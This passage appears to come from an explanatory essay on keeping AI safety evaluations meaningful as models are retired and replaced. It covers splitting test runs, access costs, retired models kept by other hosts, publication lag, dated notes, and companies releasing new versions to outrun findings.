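Adding predecessors doubles the number of models in the invented study from three to six. Evaluators who can't do twice as many runs can divide the original 1,200 among the six models, 200 each. The margin of error on the gap between Alder 5 and Birch 3 would grow from about 5 points to 7. Cedar's result would still be clear, but small differences between the other two would be harder to detect.

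Dividing the runs doesn't help if staff have to build a separate set-up for each model or grade long transcripts by hand. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that research funders pay for API access, since academics without such funding may only be able to test old models. The International Network considers it unresolved what evaluators with few resources should prioritise. Disclosure should probably come first because it requires almost no resources, followed by testing a second version of each model.

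A retired model may still be available from another host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Bedrock kept one of Cohere's models for about 11 months after Cohere had retired it. Evaluators who use such a copy should name the host. Other closed models may not be available anywhere. Saved transcripts would let researchers grade the old answers again, but not ask new questions.

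Peer review can take longer than the interval between two model releases. Iacono partly addressed this problem in his paper. He stopped collecting studies on 17 July 2026, and by 27 July Google had announced two more models. He added a dated note naming them and explaining that they didn't affect his findings, which concerned published studies, not current models. He suggests releasing time-sensitive results as a preprint and using the journal article for conclusions that should last longer.

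This kind of note is less useful in a safety comparison, where the new model might change the ranking. Readers learn that the result may be out of date, but not what the new result would be. Journalists may also quote the abstract and leave out the note.

A company could try to escape every finding by releasing a new version just before or after publication. Dating the findings removes much of the benefit, because a finding about Cedar 8 in September stays true after Cedar 9 is released. A record of several poor versions also gives readers more reason to ask the company for evidence of improvement. That record doesn't settle how the next version will behave, since Google's Gemma 4 did much better than Gemma 3 on Mitra's attacks. If the evaluators have already announced that they will re-test each new flagship, the company knows that a release won't end the scrutiny.

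The company still decides when to release a model and who gets access to it, while evaluators usually have to pay for each round of tests. The company's terms of service may also restrict outside benchmarking, and Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their proposed re-evaluation rules wouldn't remove this barrier. Even with good reporting, the public may have only the company's own safety results for the first weeks after a release, when many people are trying the new model.
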